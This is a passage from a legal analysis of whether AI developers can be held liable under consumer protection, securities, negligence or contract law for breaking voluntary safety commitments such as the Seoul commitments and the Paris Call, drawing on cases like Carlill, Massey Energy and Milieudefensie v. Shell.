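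Even so, the developer in the example would probably escape this rule if it had not mentioned the Call in its marketing. Signing a declaration at a conference is not a commercial practice, because a commercial practice must be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Writing "Signatory of the Paris Call" on a subscription page would count. A reference in a long safety framework is a doubtful case, since few consumers would read the framework before subscribing.

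Other parts of the directive do not depend on a code. Article 6(1) covers false information about a product's risks or the results of tests on it. Article 7 covers misleading consumers by hiding important information they need or providing it too late. If the payment risk affected people who used the model for their own shopping, they might rely on Article 7 whether or not the developer had signed anything. The shops could not rely on it because they are businesses.

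The European Union also bans a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code, even if the claim has no effect on consumers. Sakana AI's status as a Paris signatory is uncertain, so the company would need to confirm that it signed before advertising its signature in Europe.

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has required companies that advertise their future environmental performance to have a detailed public plan that an independent expert checks regularly. There is no equivalent requirement for promises about AI safety.

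#### The British rule

Britain has a similar rule in section 226 of its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which has applied since 6 April 2025. The law firm Kangs Solicitors says the rule covers failure to comply with a "requirement" in a code, so aspirational wording probably does not count in Britain either.

Under the official guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), an enforcer can prove an effect on consumers without evidence that real people changed their minds, and the decision affected can be as small as clicking through to a website. In one of the guidance's examples, a clothing supplier that tells retailers how much recycled material its products contain must be truthful, even though it does not sell to the public. By the same reasoning, a developer that licenses its model for use in a consumer app could be liable for what it tells the app's maker. Britain's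 competition authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### What a developer tells investors

The developer's investors might also sue if its share price fell when the payment risk became public. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, they would have to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement. They would also have to prove that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

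Courts often dismiss claims based on general statements of values. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders after the chief executive violated the company's published ethics code. The judges considered the code inherently aspirational because it described how staff should behave rather than how they actually behaved. Courts would probably treat a developer's statement that it "supports the goals of the Seoul commitments" the same way.

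Massey Energy's shareholders sued after an explosion killed 29 people in one of its coal mines in 2010. The company had told investors that safety was its priority and had published favourable injury rates. A federal judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2012, and the company later settled for $265 million. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it told investors that outside experts had tested every model before release when they had tested only some.

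If the developer said nothing about cyber risks, however, the Paris promise would do little to help its investors. The US Supreme Court held in Macquarie v. Moab (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The investors would need to point to a half-truth, such as a claim that tests had found no serious criminal uses.

A stock market listing makes liability easier to establish. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares issued under a misleading registration statement need not prove that the company meant to mislead them. It is unclear whether any listing documents from OpenAI or Anthropic mention the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call. If they do, liability will depend largely on the wording. A claim to comply is a factual statement that investors can test. A warning that the company "may" fail to meet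 its commitments gives it some protection, but not if it knows it has already failed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company for presenting privacy problems as a future possibility after it had discovered one.

### Negligence and soft law

The shops could sue for negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and damage that the breach caused. Courts often look at industry practice to decide how much care was reasonable, but they can require more. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that could have received storm warnings, though most tugs had none. A claimant could therefore cite the declarations as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even if many developers ignored them.

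Dutch judges have gone further in using soft law. In Milieudefensie v. Shell (2021), a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to reduce its group's net carbon emissions, including those from customers' use of its products, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The environmental group Milieudefensie relied on a Dutch rule that people and companies must take the care that unwritten law requires. To decide what this meant for Shell, the judges drew on the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and considered it irrelevant whether Shell had endorsed them. On that reasoning, staying away from Paris would not by itself free Meta from a duty of care.

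An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. Like the lower court, it drew on soft law and held that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but it found no agreed standard that set a percentage for an individual company. It also thought that other suppliers might replace any fuel Shell stopped selling, so the climate might not benefit. Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court in 2025.

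A court that followed the appeal judges might accept that a developer must warn people about serious known dangers, but refuse to order it to publish results within 30 days of every release. None of the declarations sets such a deadline. The lack of a deadline would matter less in a claim for damages after an attack, because the judge would only have to decide whether saying nothing was careless, not how much every developer should publish in future.

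The shops would find duty and causation hard to prove. Many common-law courts are reluctant to award damages for a purely financial loss to someone who had no dealings with the defendant, especially when a criminal caused the loss. The shops would also have to show that they would have acted on a warning in time. A patient injured in an attack on a hospital would have a stronger claim, but would still have to prove that a warning would have prevented the injury.

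### Why a declaration is not usually a contract

A contract normally requires an agreement, definite terms and, in English law, an intention to create legal relations. English and American courts also generally require consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return.

A public promise can meet these conditions. In Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), a company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show that it was serious. The English Court of Appeal made the company pay Mrs Carlill. The company had specified who would receive the money, how much and for what, and she had used the product as directed and caught influenza.

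The companies did none of this at Seoul or in Paris. They called the Seoul commitments voluntary, which is strong evidence that they did not intend to be legally bound, and they offered the public nothing in return for a particular act. It would also be hard to identify the other party to any contract. That party could be another signatory, a government or every user, and none of them clearly gave anything in exchange for the promise to disclose.

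English judges have also declined to treat statements of company policy as guarantees. In 1989 the Court of Appeal considered a letter in which a Malaysian mining company told a bank that its "policy" was to keep a subsidiary able to pay its debts. The subsidiary failed, and the bank sued and lost. The judges held that the company had described its policy at the time but had not promised to maintain it.

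A large customer can avoid these difficulties by writing the promise into its own contract. A hospital could require the developer to disclose known cyber risks to it within seven days and to pay an agreed sum for each failure. The hospital would then have a right to disclosure, even if the wording came from the Paris Call, but this would not help the shops unless they had contracts of their own.

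### Whether liability discourages promises

If a company can be sued for breaking a voluntary promise, the easiest precaution is not to make one. Deception law can strengthen this incentive, because a developer that promises a lot and falls slightly short may be easier to sue than one that promises nothing. There are signs of similar caution in climate policy. The consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies in 2022 and found that almost a quarter of those with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them. Fear of being accused of greenwashing is a plausible reason, though they may have had others.

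Experience with Safe Harbor suggests the opposite. The FTC brought its Buzz case in 2011, yet by September 2013 the European Commission counted 3,246 participating companies, and the programme kept growing until the EU's top court struck it down in 2015. The comparison is imperfect because Safe Harbor members could bring European data to the United States, while developers that sign an AI declaration gain mostly goodwill.

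More recent events also count against the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, less than four weeks after news of the FTC subpoenas and the lawsuits by eight states. The threat of liability evidently did not stop them from making new promises. But it may have affected the wording, since a company worried about lawsuits has good reason to ask for phrases like "as appropriate".

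A company can also limit its liability by promising only what it expects to do and correcting its public statements when its practice changes. Deception law would then mainly discourage inaccurate promises, which are worse than no promise for a customer who relies on them. This argument is less convincing for ambitious safety goals, because a developer may not know whether it can meet them. The law already protects honest goals to some extent, through the exclusion of aspirational commitments in Europe and the American cases on general statements.

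Liability for broken promises has little effect on the most secretive developers, because they can avoid it by declining to sign. A statute that requires every large developer to disclose the same information removes that advantage.
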